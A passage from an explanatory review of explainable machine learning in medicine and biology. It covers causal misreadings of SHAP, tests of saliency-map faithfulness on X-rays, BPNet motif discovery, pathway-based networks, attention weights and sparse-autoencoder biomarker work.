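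The researchers coloured the five bars grey in their plot and warned readers not to interpret them as causes. They presented the analysis as a way to choose features for further study, which is a reasonable use. However, the other 15 features aren't necessarily causes either. Their values come from the same reports, and which illnesses and drugs a report lists also depends on who wrote it and how carefully.

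### Where the causal reading fails

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, built a simulation in which they knew every cause. They generated 20,000 hospital patients and trained XGBoost to predict kidney disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. The model was well calibrated and had an AUC of 0.80 on 100,000 new patients.

In the simulation, diabetes caused kidney disease and led doctors to prescribe insulin. Insulin had no effect on the kidneys, but it was the most important feature in a model that had no information about diabetes.

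The following numbers, which are not from the simulation, show where the mistake occurs. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have diabetes, and that 40% of the diabetics and 10% of the others have kidney disease. Half the diabetics take insulin, and nobody else does. Kidney disease then affects 40 of the 100 insulin users (40%), 120 of the other 900 patients (13%) and 16% of patients overall. A researcher with a model that uses only insulin might reason as follows:

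1. The model predicts a 40% risk for a patient who takes insulin.
2. SHAP gives insulin a score of +24 percentage points, the difference from the average.
3. Changing "insulin" from yes to no in the patient's record lowers the predicted risk to 13%.
4. Taking the patient off insulin would therefore lower the patient's risk to 13%.

The first three statements are true. The fourth is false because the patient would still have diabetes and a 40% risk, and could come to serious harm without insulin. In the notation of causal inference, the researcher has confused two averages:

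E[Y | X = x] and E[Y | do(X = x)]

A model trained on ordinary records estimates the average outcome among people who happen to have the value x. An explanation of the model can't turn this into an estimate of what the average would be if someone gave everyone that value.

The other features were misleading in different ways. Smoking caused kidney disease by raising blood pressure, but it ranked last because the model already included each patient's blood pressure. Age raised the risk in the simulated population, yet SHAP showed older patients at lower risk. Both old age and kidney disease made hospitalisation more likely, so a young person in hospital was more likely than an old one to be there because of kidney disease. This pattern would be useful for prediction in similar hospitals, although it reverses the true effect of age. Carriero and colleagues stress that a readable model would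 have the same problem, as the Table 2 fallacy shows for regression coefficients.

### How the mistake gets into papers

Sarpong and Commey list causal claims they found in published work. One is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by its attribution score. This is wrong even as a description of the model, because the score measures a difference from a baseline rather than the effect of one more unit. Another is that a feature with a higher score matters more to the underlying phenomenon.

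The wording is often less direct. *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* says an earlier SHAP analysis revealed a "dose-effect relationship" between heavy metals and heart disease. In *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care*, Yadav and Gupta (2026) describe the top SHAP features of an immunotherapy model as "key drivers" that help connect its output to "actionable biology".

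A disclaimer may not be enough to correct this impression. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome* warns that SHAP does not infer causality, but the warning appears in a section headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis". *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, a study of fertility treatment, warns more clearly that a high SHAP value for embryo quality doesn't mean that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a live birth.

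Doctors may read the plots causally too. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians rated a SHAP plot of heart disease predictors 4.5 out of 5 on average, higher than any other format. One praised it for showing "the most important risk drivers". The clinicians also saw statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%". That statement describes changing the model's input, as in step 3 above, but its wording suggests a treatment, as in step 4.

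Researchers can add causal information to an attribution method. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives an example in which ordinary Shapley values make a feature appear to protect against diabetes, then corrects them using a diagram of which variables cause which. Researchers have to supply the diagram themselves, so they must already know much of what they hope to discover.

### How saliency maps work

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which colours the regions that influenced a prediction. The simplest kind shows the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel. These gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots.

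Grad-CAM, one of the most popular methods, uses the network's last layer of pattern detectors instead. Each detector k produces a coarse grid Aₖ that shows how strongly its pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM calculates

map = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

where αₖ is the gradient of the diagnosis score with respect to detector k, averaged over the grid. If two detectors have weights of 0.5 and −0.2 and strengths of 3 and 2 in one cell, that cell scores 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1. Software then enlarges the grid and lays it over the image in colour. In many networks, the grid for an image of 224 by 224 pixels has only 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels. The smooth patches of colour look more precise than they are.

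### Tests on chest X-rays

In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2021) tested eight methods of making saliency maps on two sets of chest X-rays. They first checked whether the maps marked the same areas as radiologists had. The score is precision averaged over all thresholds, with 1 being perfect. For pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, the maps scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained to outline the condition scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the maps scored between 0.160 and 0.519, compared with 0.596 for a network trained to locate it.

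A low score doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. If a network recognises pneumothorax by the drain doctors insert to treat it, a faithful map should highlight the drain. The researchers therefore also replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, because a map that hardly changes after this can't be showing what the network learned. Five of the eight methods failed this test on the pneumothorax images, and two failed it on the pneumonia images. The study also tested whether maps stayed similar after retraining. Every method failed at least one of the study's tests.

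In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, for which its coarse grid is least suitable.

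Some tests of explanations give better results because they are easier to pass. For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and judged that 95% at least partly matched the expected region, although 9% highlighted artefacts in the image. All 100 maps came from X-rays that the network had classified correctly, so the review doesn't show whether a map would help a doctor notice a wrong diagnosis. Even when a map highlights the region a clinician expects, it can't show that the network used what the clinician sees there.

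### False reassurance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that explanations of individual predictions can't do what doctors want from them. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a chest image, and a heat map highlights the part of one lung that influenced the diagnosis. That region may contain a cloudy patch typical of pneumonia, but also the edge of the heart, a blood vessel and traces of image processing. The map doesn't show which of these the network used.

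The doctor has to fill this gap, and tends to assume that the network relied on what a doctor would have looked for. A map that highlights a sensible place then increases confidence in the diagnosis, whether or not the network had a sound basis for it. Ghassemi and colleagues add that the explanation can itself be wrong, and that the doctor cannot check it for an individual patient. They recommend thorough validation instead, and warn against making explanations a condition for using a model.

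A later experiment tested whether explanations help doctors notice a bad model. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Without help, their accuracy was 73.0%. A sound model's predictions raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with saliency maps. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without maps and 9.1 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The maps therefore gave little protection against the biased model, even when they highlighted irrelevant parts of the image.

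Ghassemi and colleagues limit their argument to decisions about individual patients, and accept that explanations can help developers and auditors study a model as a whole. Cinà and colleagues (2025) weigh seven criticisms of explanation methods in medicine and find no decisive reason to stop looking for better methods. This leaves open whether doctors should rely on current methods.

### Reporting guidelines and regulation

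Despite SHAP's popularity, TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for reporting prediction models, doesn't require a SHAP plot. Under the guideline, researchers should describe how they built and tested a model, how they addressed fairness, and how others can obtain its predictions for new patients. Under CLAIM, a checklist for medical imaging studies, researchers who use explanation methods should report how they validated them. Most of the ultrasound studies that Shi and colleagues examined apparently did not do so.

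Fotopoulos's review of cancer imaging discusses the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it properly. The Act doesn't prescribe a method or require a readable model. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's older data protection law gives patients a right to an explanation.

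In the United States, some software that advises doctors is exempt from regulation as a medical device, but only if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption, and regulators have approved many opaque imaging systems on evidence of their performance. These rules don't treat an explanation as evidence about the cause of a disease.

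### Auditing the COVID-19 models

Explanations can help researchers find out why a model performs worse on data from new sources. Networks trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from the original sources, but between 0.7 and 0.8 on images from other hospitals. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) used explanations to discover that the networks relied on text markers in the X-rays.

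Saliency maps highlighted the lungs, the markers and the edges of the images. The team also trained a generative network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The network altered the lungs, but also text markers and the brightness of the image borders, so these features differed systematically between the positive and negative X-rays.

An audit like this can succeed even if the explanation is imperfect. Auditors need only one serious fault to show that a model is unsafe, so the explanation can miss others or highlight some harmless regions. They can check each suspicion within minutes by editing an image and rerunning the model, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped markers. They also know in advance that a text marker isn't a symptom, so they can recognise a model's reliance on one as a fault.

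Researchers looking for a mechanism lack these advantages. Their claim is about the organism, so rerunning the model can't confirm it, and a laboratory experiment may take months. If an unfamiliar gene ranks highly, they can't tell from the ranking whether it is a discovery or an artifact, like a text marker in an image.

An audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a fault. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on irrelevant signals. The explanation methods they tested were unreliable at revealing a signal when the user didn't already know what to look for. DeGrave and colleagues, by contrast, knew from the poor results at other hospitals that a fault existed.

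### Opaque models in care and in discovery

If explanations reassure doctors without good reason, one response is to use only readable models. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (Bektaş and Gönen, 2025) argues for this, partly because false patterns in a black box can stay hidden until they cause errors in practice. Others would accept unexplained black boxes that have passed demanding tests.

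The philosopher Alex John London defends the second view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. London argues that medicine shouldn't give up accuracy for explanations where it lacks reliable causal knowledge. Watson and colleagues (2019) similarly argue that doctors have a duty to use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque.

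The comparison with aspirin sets a high standard, because a drug trial measures what happens to patients who receive the drug, whereas external validation only checks a model's predictions against outcomes. An impact study is closer to a drug trial, since it compares patients whose doctors use the model with patients whose doctors don't. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) calls for both external validation and impact studies as the basis for trust. It also warns that doctors may wrongly reject a good model because its explanation conflicts with what they know, as they might with the negative effect of age in the kidney simulation.

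Opaque models often predict no better than interpretable ones, though the defence also assumes that they do. Chang, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement*, built a regression whose coefficients vary between groups of patients. They trained it on about 1.2 million American hospital stays to predict readmission or death within 30 days. Its AUC on later stays was about 0.75, competitive with XGBoost and a deep network. It used 3,143 yes-or-no features, so a person could read each coefficient but not take in the whole model. The researchers knew exactly how the model computed its predictions, so they could check SHAP's explanations against it, and they found them inconsistent with it.

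An opaque model can still be worth using when it finds a signal that doctors can't. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence* (Giacobbe, Marelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that distinguishes fungal from bacterial bloodstream infections using earlier fungal colonisation and routine tests such as platelet counts. Among more than 12,000 infections, it identified 70% of the fungal ones and correctly ruled out fungal infection in 58% of the others, about as well as older models based on known risk factors. No doctor could make that prediction from such nonspecific tests. Giacobbe and colleagues mention the argument that only validation should matter because doctors' own reasoning is opaque too, but they find it incomplete. They also worry about whether patients can give informed consent to decisions that nobody can explain.

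A hospital could use such a network without knowing why it works, if trials showed that patients benefited. A biologist would learn from the same trials only that the blood tests contain some information about the type of infection. The fungus might affect platelets, or patients with low platelets might receive treatments that make fungal infections more likely. The network would be equally accurate and useful to the hospital in either case, but the biologist would need to run different experiments.

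Similarly, doctors used aspirin successfully for decades without knowing how it worked. In 1971, John Vane showed in laboratory experiments that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, molecules involved in pain and inflammation. His experiments gave chemists a process to target with new drugs, which they could not have identified from the evidence that aspirin relieved pain.

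## Explanations in omics research

When researchers use an explanation to choose which gene or stretch of DNA to study next, they can correct a misleading explanation if someone tests it in an experiment.

Alhamrani, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Multi-Omics Characterization of Blood Cancers*, reviewed 89 studies of leukaemia, lymphoma and myeloma. The most common form of explanation was ranking features by importance, used in 45 studies (50.6%). In 56, researchers compared their findings with earlier literature, and in 31 they did external validation. These counts are approximate. The reviewers extracted the data with the chatbot Claude and checked them by hand, but their abstract counts explainability in only 19 studies.

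Comparison with the literature is a weak test here too. Suppose a tenth of all genes have appeared in at least one paper on leukaemia. A random list of 50 genes will then contain about five of them, which could make the list seem to be supported by earlier research.

### Three pitfalls

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology*, describe three common mistakes. The first is to rely on one explanation method. They cite work on models that identify a tissue from its gene activity, in which different methods ranked different genes highest. They recommend trying several methods with several settings, as Enformer's developers did when they compared attention scores, gradients and the effects of altering the sequence to explain their DNA model. If the methods conflict, researchers can check which of them recovers a known biological mechanism.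 Agreement can also mislead, because methods that work in similar ways can share the same fault.

The second mistake is to stop before the scores have a biological meaning. A DNA model can score every base, but people can learn little from a million scored bases until software groups them into recurring patterns. For gene scores, the usual next step is enrichment analysis, which tests whether the top genes include more members of a known group than expected by chance. Suppose the top 100 of 20,000 genes include 8 of the 200 genes involved in inflammation. Only about one would be expected by chance, so inflammation looks important. But if the laboratory measured only 2,000 genes, chosen for their role in immunity and including all 200, about ten would be expected by chance, and finding 8 would be no evidence that inflammation matters.

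The third mistake is to show only the cases that agree with prior knowledge. Researchers may show the few stretches of DNA where high scores coincide with known binding sites, or list only the top genes that earlier studies had already linked to the disease. Chen and colleagues think authors usually do this to show their best examples, not to mislead. They recommend measuring agreement with prior knowledge over the whole dataset and reporting the high scores that don't agree with it.

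Explaining only selected cases can be reasonable if it suits the question. *Refining sequence-to-activity models by increasing model resolution* (2026) compares a new model of DNA in 90 immune cell types with an older one. The researchers explained 1,082 sequences that the new model predicted well, and better than the older one, in all five training runs. They found 23 groups of DNA patterns that were significantly more common in the new model's explanations. This suggests where the improvement came from, but it can't show how often the new model's explanations are wrong, because the researchers left out the sequences that the model predicted badly.

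### In-silico mutagenesis

The most direct way to explain a model of DNA is to mutate the sequence in the computer and run the model again. For each position i and each alternative base b, in-silico mutagenesis calculates

score(i, b) = f(sequence with b at position i) − f(original sequence)

where f is the model's prediction. A sequence of 1,000 bases has three alternatives at each position, so this takes 3,000 predictions. If most mutations barely change the predicted binding of a protein but seven neighbouring bases each lower it sharply, those seven probably form the site that the model relies on.

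The scores directly measure the model's response to each mutation, so they are accurate for single mutations. But they can miss redundant sites. If a sequence has two copies of a binding site and one is enough for the model to make the same prediction, mutating either copy alone changes nothing, and both look irrelevant. Testing all pairs of mutations would reveal this, but a sequence of 1,000 bases has about 4.5 million pairs.

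DeepLIFT, which needs less computation, compares the network's output for a sequence with its output for a reference sequence. It passes the difference back through the layers and divides it among the bases, scoring all of them at once. As with integrated gradients, the scores depend on the choice of reference.

### How BPNet revealed binding rules

Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and switch genes on or off. Each recognises a short pattern of bases, called a motif. Biologists know many motifs, but much less about how the arrangement of several motifs affects binding. Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) studied this with a deep network called BPNet in *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*.

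Researchers measured where four transcription factors, Oct4, Sox2, Nanog and Klf4, bind in mouse embryonic stem cells, and trained BPNet to predict the binding at every base from the DNA sequence alone. The data covered 147,974 regions of 1,000 bases each. On chromosomes held out of training, BPNet located the peaks of binding about as accurately as a repeat of the experiment did. It was worse at predicting total binding in a region, with a correlation of 0.62 compared with 0.94 between repeats.

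The researchers then turned the base scores into motifs:

1. DeepLIFT scores each base for its contribution to the predicted binding of each protein.
2. A program called TF-MoDISco cuts out the short stretches with high scores.
3. It aligns these stretches and clusters the similar ones.
4. It averages the scores within each cluster, so that the resulting motif shows how much each base contributes to binding.

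An ordinary motif shows how often each base occurs at each position, whereas contribution scores show how much each base affects the model's prediction. TF-MoDISco found 51 patterns, 18 of which were unusually long. Most of these 18 came from retrotransposons, sequences that have copied themselves to many places in the genome. Because the copies are nearly identical, every base in them is common at its position, but the contribution scores highlighted the short parts that the proteins bind. Avsec and colleagues reported all 51 patterns before choosing 11 for further work, which Chen and colleagues cite as a remedy for selective reporting.

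Some results were already known and served as positive controls. In the motif that Oct4 and Sox2 bind together, the highest-scoring bases were the ones that a closely related pair of proteins touches in a crystal structure.

To study arrangement, the team placed motif A in random DNA sequences and recorded the predicted binding there. They then added motif B at various distances and calculated

interaction = predicted binding at A with B present / predicted binding at A alone

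A ratio of 1.5 means B raises binding at A by half. A Sox2 motif raised the predicted binding of Nanog, but a Nanog motif did not raise that of Sox2. The effect on Nanog also rose and fell with the distance between the motifs, in a cycle of about 10.5 bases, the length of one turn of the DNA helix. This suggests Nanog binds best when the two motifs face the same side of the helix.

Nobody had built this cycle into the network, and earlier methods had not found it. Once they knew what to look for, the researchers found the same cycle both in the distances between Nanog motifs in the genome and in the original binding measurements. Just counting the most frequent distances between motifs would have been misleading, because 83% of the top 1% came from retrotransposons.

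### The genome-editing test

Avsec and colleagues next chose one region of the mouse genome that contains both a Sox2 and a Nanog motif. They used CRISPR to change two bases in one motif or the other, grew three independent cell lines for each mutation, and measured binding again.

| Mutated motif | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Lost at the motif | Almost lost near the mutation, reduced at the Nanog motif |
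| Nanog | No noticeable change | Lost at the motif, reduced nearby |

BPNet had predicted all four results, including the one-way influence of Sox2 on Nanog. The experiment changed the cause and observed the effect, which no explanation method can do. But it covered only one region and measured binding rather than gene activity. It also didn't change the distance between motifs, so the evidence for the 10.5-base cycle still comes from patterns in unedited DNA.

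Other researchers have since used the method widely. *Interpreting regulatory mechanisms of Hippo signaling through a deep learning sequence model* (2025) applies it to a signalling pathway in mouse trophoblast stem cells and finds motifs where several proteins bind in combination. *JASPAR 2026*, the latest edition of a standard motif database, includes patterns from BPNet models for 240 human transcription factors. Its curators checked these patterns against binding experiments done outside cells.

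The method can also find patterns that come from the experiment rather than the cell. Researchers often look for stretches of DNA that are open to proteins by using DNase I, an enzyme that cuts exposed DNA but cuts some sequences more readily than others. In one example from *ChromBPNet* (2025), explanations of the uncorrected predictions highlighted the sequences that the enzyme cuts most readily. The researchers had trained a second network to predict this bias, and when they removed that network's contribution, the motifs of two transcription factors stood out instead. The first explanation was faithful, since the model needed the enzyme's bias to predict the measurements. The team recognised the fault because they knew how the enzyme behaves.

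### The search for a new antibiotic class

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2023), Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues used explanations to look for drugs. They tested 39,312 compounds to see which stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and which harmed human cells. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as atoms linked by bonds. With these networks, they predicted both properties for another 12,076,365 compounds.

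For the compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, they looked for the part of the molecule responsible for the predicted activity. They used a Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly removes atoms and bonds from the molecule and runs the network on what remains. The search mostly explores removals that keep the predicted activity high. Suppose a molecule of 30 atoms has a predicted activity of 0.8, and a fragment of 12 atoms still has 0.7 by itself. The fragment accounts for most of the prediction, and chemists can look for other molecules that contain it.

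The researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Those that worked against *S. aureus* came disproportionately from the families that shared such a fragment. One family acted against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and reduced MRSA skin and thigh infections in mice.

The fragment explained the network's prediction but not how the drug kills bacteria. Further experiments suggested that the compounds disrupt the electrochemical gradient across the bacterial membrane.

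*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* (2026) contrasts this search with the discovery of halicin, an antibiotic that Stokes and colleagues found in 2020 with an unexplained neural network, and presents the change as a major advance. But halicin also cured infections in mice, and its discoverers used experiments to work out how it kills bacteria. A drug search can therefore succeed without an explanation. In this search, the explanation gave chemists a family of related molecules to modify, whereas an unexplained prediction would have given them a single compound to start from.

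### Why these explanations were useful

Researchers in both projects could act on what the inputs represented. A laboratory can edit a run of seven bases, and a chemist can synthesise a group of atoms. Both teams could also check the model against known cases, because the Oct4-Sox2 motif was familiar and the screened compounds included most known antibiotics. Most importantly, both teams did an experiment that could have proved them wrong. The heart cell study also ended with such an experiment, in which researchers silenced genes that random forests had picked out.

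Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) review research on plants and their microbes in *From Prediction to Mechanism*. Between explaining a model and establishing a mechanism, they place a stage called interpretation, which relates the explanation to known biology. They describe a study of 198 soybean varieties under drought, in which SHAP highlighted the plant compound daidzin and a soil microbe. Even if both fit what biologists know about drought, establishing a mechanism would still require adding or removing the compound or the microbe to see whether the plants coped differently.

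### Networks wired to follow known pathways

Some researchers try to avoid having to explain a black box by building a neural network whose parts have biological names from the start. In these pathway-based networks, each unit represents a gene, protein or process, and two units connect only if a database records a link between them, whereas an ordinary network connects every unit in one layer to every unit in the next and gives them no assigned meaning. After training a pathway-based network, researchers calculate an importance score for each unit and read it as the importance of what that unit represents.

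DCell, which Ma and colleagues published in 2018, predicts how well yeast grows after researchers delete genes. It arranges its units like the parts of a yeast cell, with small protein complexes feeding into larger structures and processes. Ma and colleagues scored each unit by how much better its state predicted growth than the states of its input units did. They also looked for units that behave like logic gates, such as units that switch off if either of two inputs does.

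Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, built networks (KPNNs) that follow signals through a cell in reverse. Gene activity feeds into transcription factors, these feed into signalling proteins, and those lead to a receptor on the cell surface. In one test, the network predicted from a cell's gene activity whether the researchers had stimulated its T cell receptor, with a median AUC of 0.984. Ordinary networks with the same number of units had median AUCs between 0.948 and 0.985, depending on their number of layers, and the best of them had 151 times as many connections. Restricting the connections to known biology therefore did not reduce accuracy on this task, although the task was easy.

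P-NET, the best-known network of this kind, uses mutations and changes in gene copy number from 1,013 prostate cancer patients to distinguish primary from metastatic cancer. Its units represent 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways.

### Do the scores survive a new random seed?

Biological pathways contain many alternative routes, and a neural network can use any of them. Fortelny and Bock showed how this affects importance scores by repeatedly training a network on simulated data in which two units carried the same information. The two units' scores had a correlation of −0.79 across runs, because a network that relied on one unit made little use of the other. They then used dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't depend on a single route. With dropout, both units received similar scores in every run.

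In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) retrained P-NET 50 times, changing only the random seed. All the versions predicted about equally well, and many importance scores hardly changed, but others differed clearly from the published ones. In two of the layers, the unit ranked first in the original paper usually ranked second. Another network, DTox, was much less stable. The correlation between the scores of two versions ranged from −0.98 to 0.98, so two versions could rank the units in almost opposite orders. Esser-Skala and Fortelny also reviewed 25 pathway-based models and found that only one had been trained more than once by its developers.

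Averaging over many runs solves this problem but doesn't remove the bias caused by the network's wiring. A few units in a biological network, called hubs, have far more connections than the rest, so more information passes through them whatever the data contain. To measure this bias, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET on artificial data in which every feature predicted the outcome perfectly. If the scores had reflected only the data, they would have been equal, but some units consistently scored much higher than others because of the wiring.

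They also shuffled the diagnoses, which left nothing real to learn. Many units still received scores as high as they had with the true diagnoses, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.48. Esser-Skala and Fortelny therefore propose a correction:

corrected score = score with true diagnoses − score with shuffled diagnoses

The gene for the androgen receptor, through which male hormones drive prostate cancer, kept a high score. So did MDM4, whose role the original P-NET team had confirmed in the laboratory. But the score of TP53, one of the most studied cancer genes, became negative.

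The correction made the scores more specific to each cancer. When the researchers trained P-NET on four cancers, the uncorrected scores for each pair had a correlation between 0.55 and 0.83, which would suggest that all four cancers spread for similar reasons. After the correction, the correlations fell to between −0.02 and 0.47.

A corrected score still needs interpretation. TP53 mutations are more common in metastatic prostate cancer than in primary tumours, so the correction may have removed some signal along with the bias. Extra copies of the androgen receptor gene mostly arise in response to hormone-blocking drugs. They help the tumour survive that treatment, which makes the gene a sensible drug target, but their high score doesn't mean they started the cancer.

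### Shuffled pathways

Shuffling the diagnoses shows how much the wiring affects the scores. To test whether the biological knowledge in the wiring helps at all, *Sparsity is all you need* (Caranzano and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 pathway-based models with versions whose pathway information was randomised. Overall, the randomised versions predicted as well as the originals, and three predicted better. The randomised versions also identified relevant disease genes about as well.

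The likely reason, as the title suggests, is that a network with few connections has fewer weights to fit, which reduces overfitting, and random connections reduce it just as much as pathway-based ones. Accurate predictions from a pathway-based network are therefore not evidence that its pathways are right or that the model uses them as a cell does. A unit labelled "DNA repair" receives input from DNA repair genes, but training can make it carry any information in those genes that helps the prediction, such as how fast the tumour is growing.

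### Attention weights and gene regulation

Geneformer and scGPT, two of the networks in the dispute over altered genes, are transformers. A transformer updates its description of each gene by combining information from the others:

new information for gene i = Σ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is a list of numbers that describes gene j, and the attention weight aᵢⱼ determines how much of it goes into the sum. The weights for each gene i add up to 1. A large aᵢⱼ may look like evidence that gene j regulates gene i. The Geneformer paper, "Transfer learning enables predictions in network biology," examined the weights in different layers to see how the model represents the hierarchy of gene regulation.

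Different weights can produce the same output, so the weights don't reliably identify a gene's regulator. Suppose that vⱼ is a single number, 2 for genes B and C and 0 for gene D. Weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 on B, C and D give 1.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.4, and weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 also give 1.4. A reader would name B as the regulator from the first set of weights and C from the second. Such cases are likely to be common, because genes that rise and fall together tend to have similar descriptions.

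The training task adds to the problem. Geneformer's developers hid genes from a cell's profile and trained the model to predict them. Any gene that is usually active alongside the hidden one helps with the prediction, whether it regulates the hidden gene, responds to it or shares a cause with it.

Each layer of a transformer also has several attention heads, which calculate their own weights, and researchers combine these weights in different ways. Chen and colleagues note that Enformer's developers averaged over all heads and layers, those of the C.Origami network averaged within each layer, and those of the Nucleotide Transformer examined heads one at a time. Averaging will hide a single head out of 100 that follows gene regulation, but researchers who search 100 heads for one that matches known regulation may find a match by chance.

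Computer scientists had argued about whether attention explains a model's predictions before biologists adopted it. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could often produce the same prediction in language models. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. Their reply matters less for discovery, because a researcher has to decide which of two genes to test.

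In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability* (2026), Kendiukhov tested whether attention in scGPT and Geneformer reflects biology. Attention contained some biological structure, but it mostly reflected which genes are active together. Simple measures of individual genes predicted the effects of perturbations better than attention did, and disabling the attention heads that seemed to follow gene regulation did not make the models' predictions worse. Attention weights can suggest candidate links between genes, but so can a table of correlations, which takes much less computation to produce.

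### Sparse autoencoders

A newer method looks for meaning in a network's internal numbers. Single units are hard to interpret because a large network usually spreads each concept over many units and uses each unit for many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites these numbers as a sum of a few parts:

h ≈ b + Σ zⱼdⱼ

Here h is the list of numbers the original network produces for one input, and b is a constant. Each dⱼ is a fixed pattern in those numbers, called a feature in this method, and zⱼ is its strength. There may be thousands of patterns, but training makes nearly all the strengths zero for any one input. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a pattern most strongly and try to name what they have in common.

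*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2025) applied the method to ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences, and found up to 2,548 interpretable patterns per layer, matching up to 143 known concepts, such as binding sites. The network's individual units matched at most 15 concepts per layer. In the DNA network Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues (2025) found patterns that mark the boundaries of coding segments within genes. Another pattern marks viral DNA in bacterial genomes. It also responds to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store as part of their immune defence, which suggests that it does not depend on one particular sequence.

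These results are positive controls, showing that the method can recover what biologists already know. That makes an unfamiliar pattern worth investigating but doesn't establish what it means. The patterns also depend on the random seed used in training. When Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same language model with different seeds, only about 30% of the patterns recurred in one large example. Finding a concept inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it for a given prediction.

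### From a large network to eleven features

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) tests a pattern with a simple model. Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, worked with Prima Mente, which developed the neural network Pleiades. Pleiades has 7 billion weights and analyses cell-free DNA, the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. A classifier built on Pleiades distinguishes people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. The training data came from 81 people in Oxford, about half of whom had the disease.

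The researchers trained small models, called probes, to read biological properties from the network's internal numbers. The probes recovered each fragment's length and its methylation, the chemical tags that the epigenetic clocks also use. But a probe shows only that the information is present. To find out what the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder to find patterns in the same numbers, then traced the diagnosis back to those patterns. Nine patterns accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

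This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's disease to methylation but not to fragment length. They therefore tested the idea without Pleiades:

1. They calculated seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate features.
2. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the training patients and selected useful features in each.
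3. They kept the 11 features that they had selected in at least 90 of the samples.
4. They fitted a logistic regression to these and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

They built models from methylation and from estimates of which cells the DNA came from in the same way, with these results:

| Features | AUC in the separate study | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
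| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

With 25 people, the intervals are so wide that fragment length may not be better than methylation. The combined model detected Parkinson's disease no better than chance (AUC 0.51), so it doesn't seem to respond to brain degeneration in general.

The study also doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by using the simple model. The trade publication GEN reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease with an 89% success rate, but that figure is a different measure on a different task. Avsec and colleagues made a more direct comparison with BPNet, using two linear models to predict how the openness of DNA changes when a cell loses Oct4 or Sox2. The model that used BPNet's internal numbers was more accurate than the one that used only the list of motifs,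 so the readable list left out part of what the network had learned.

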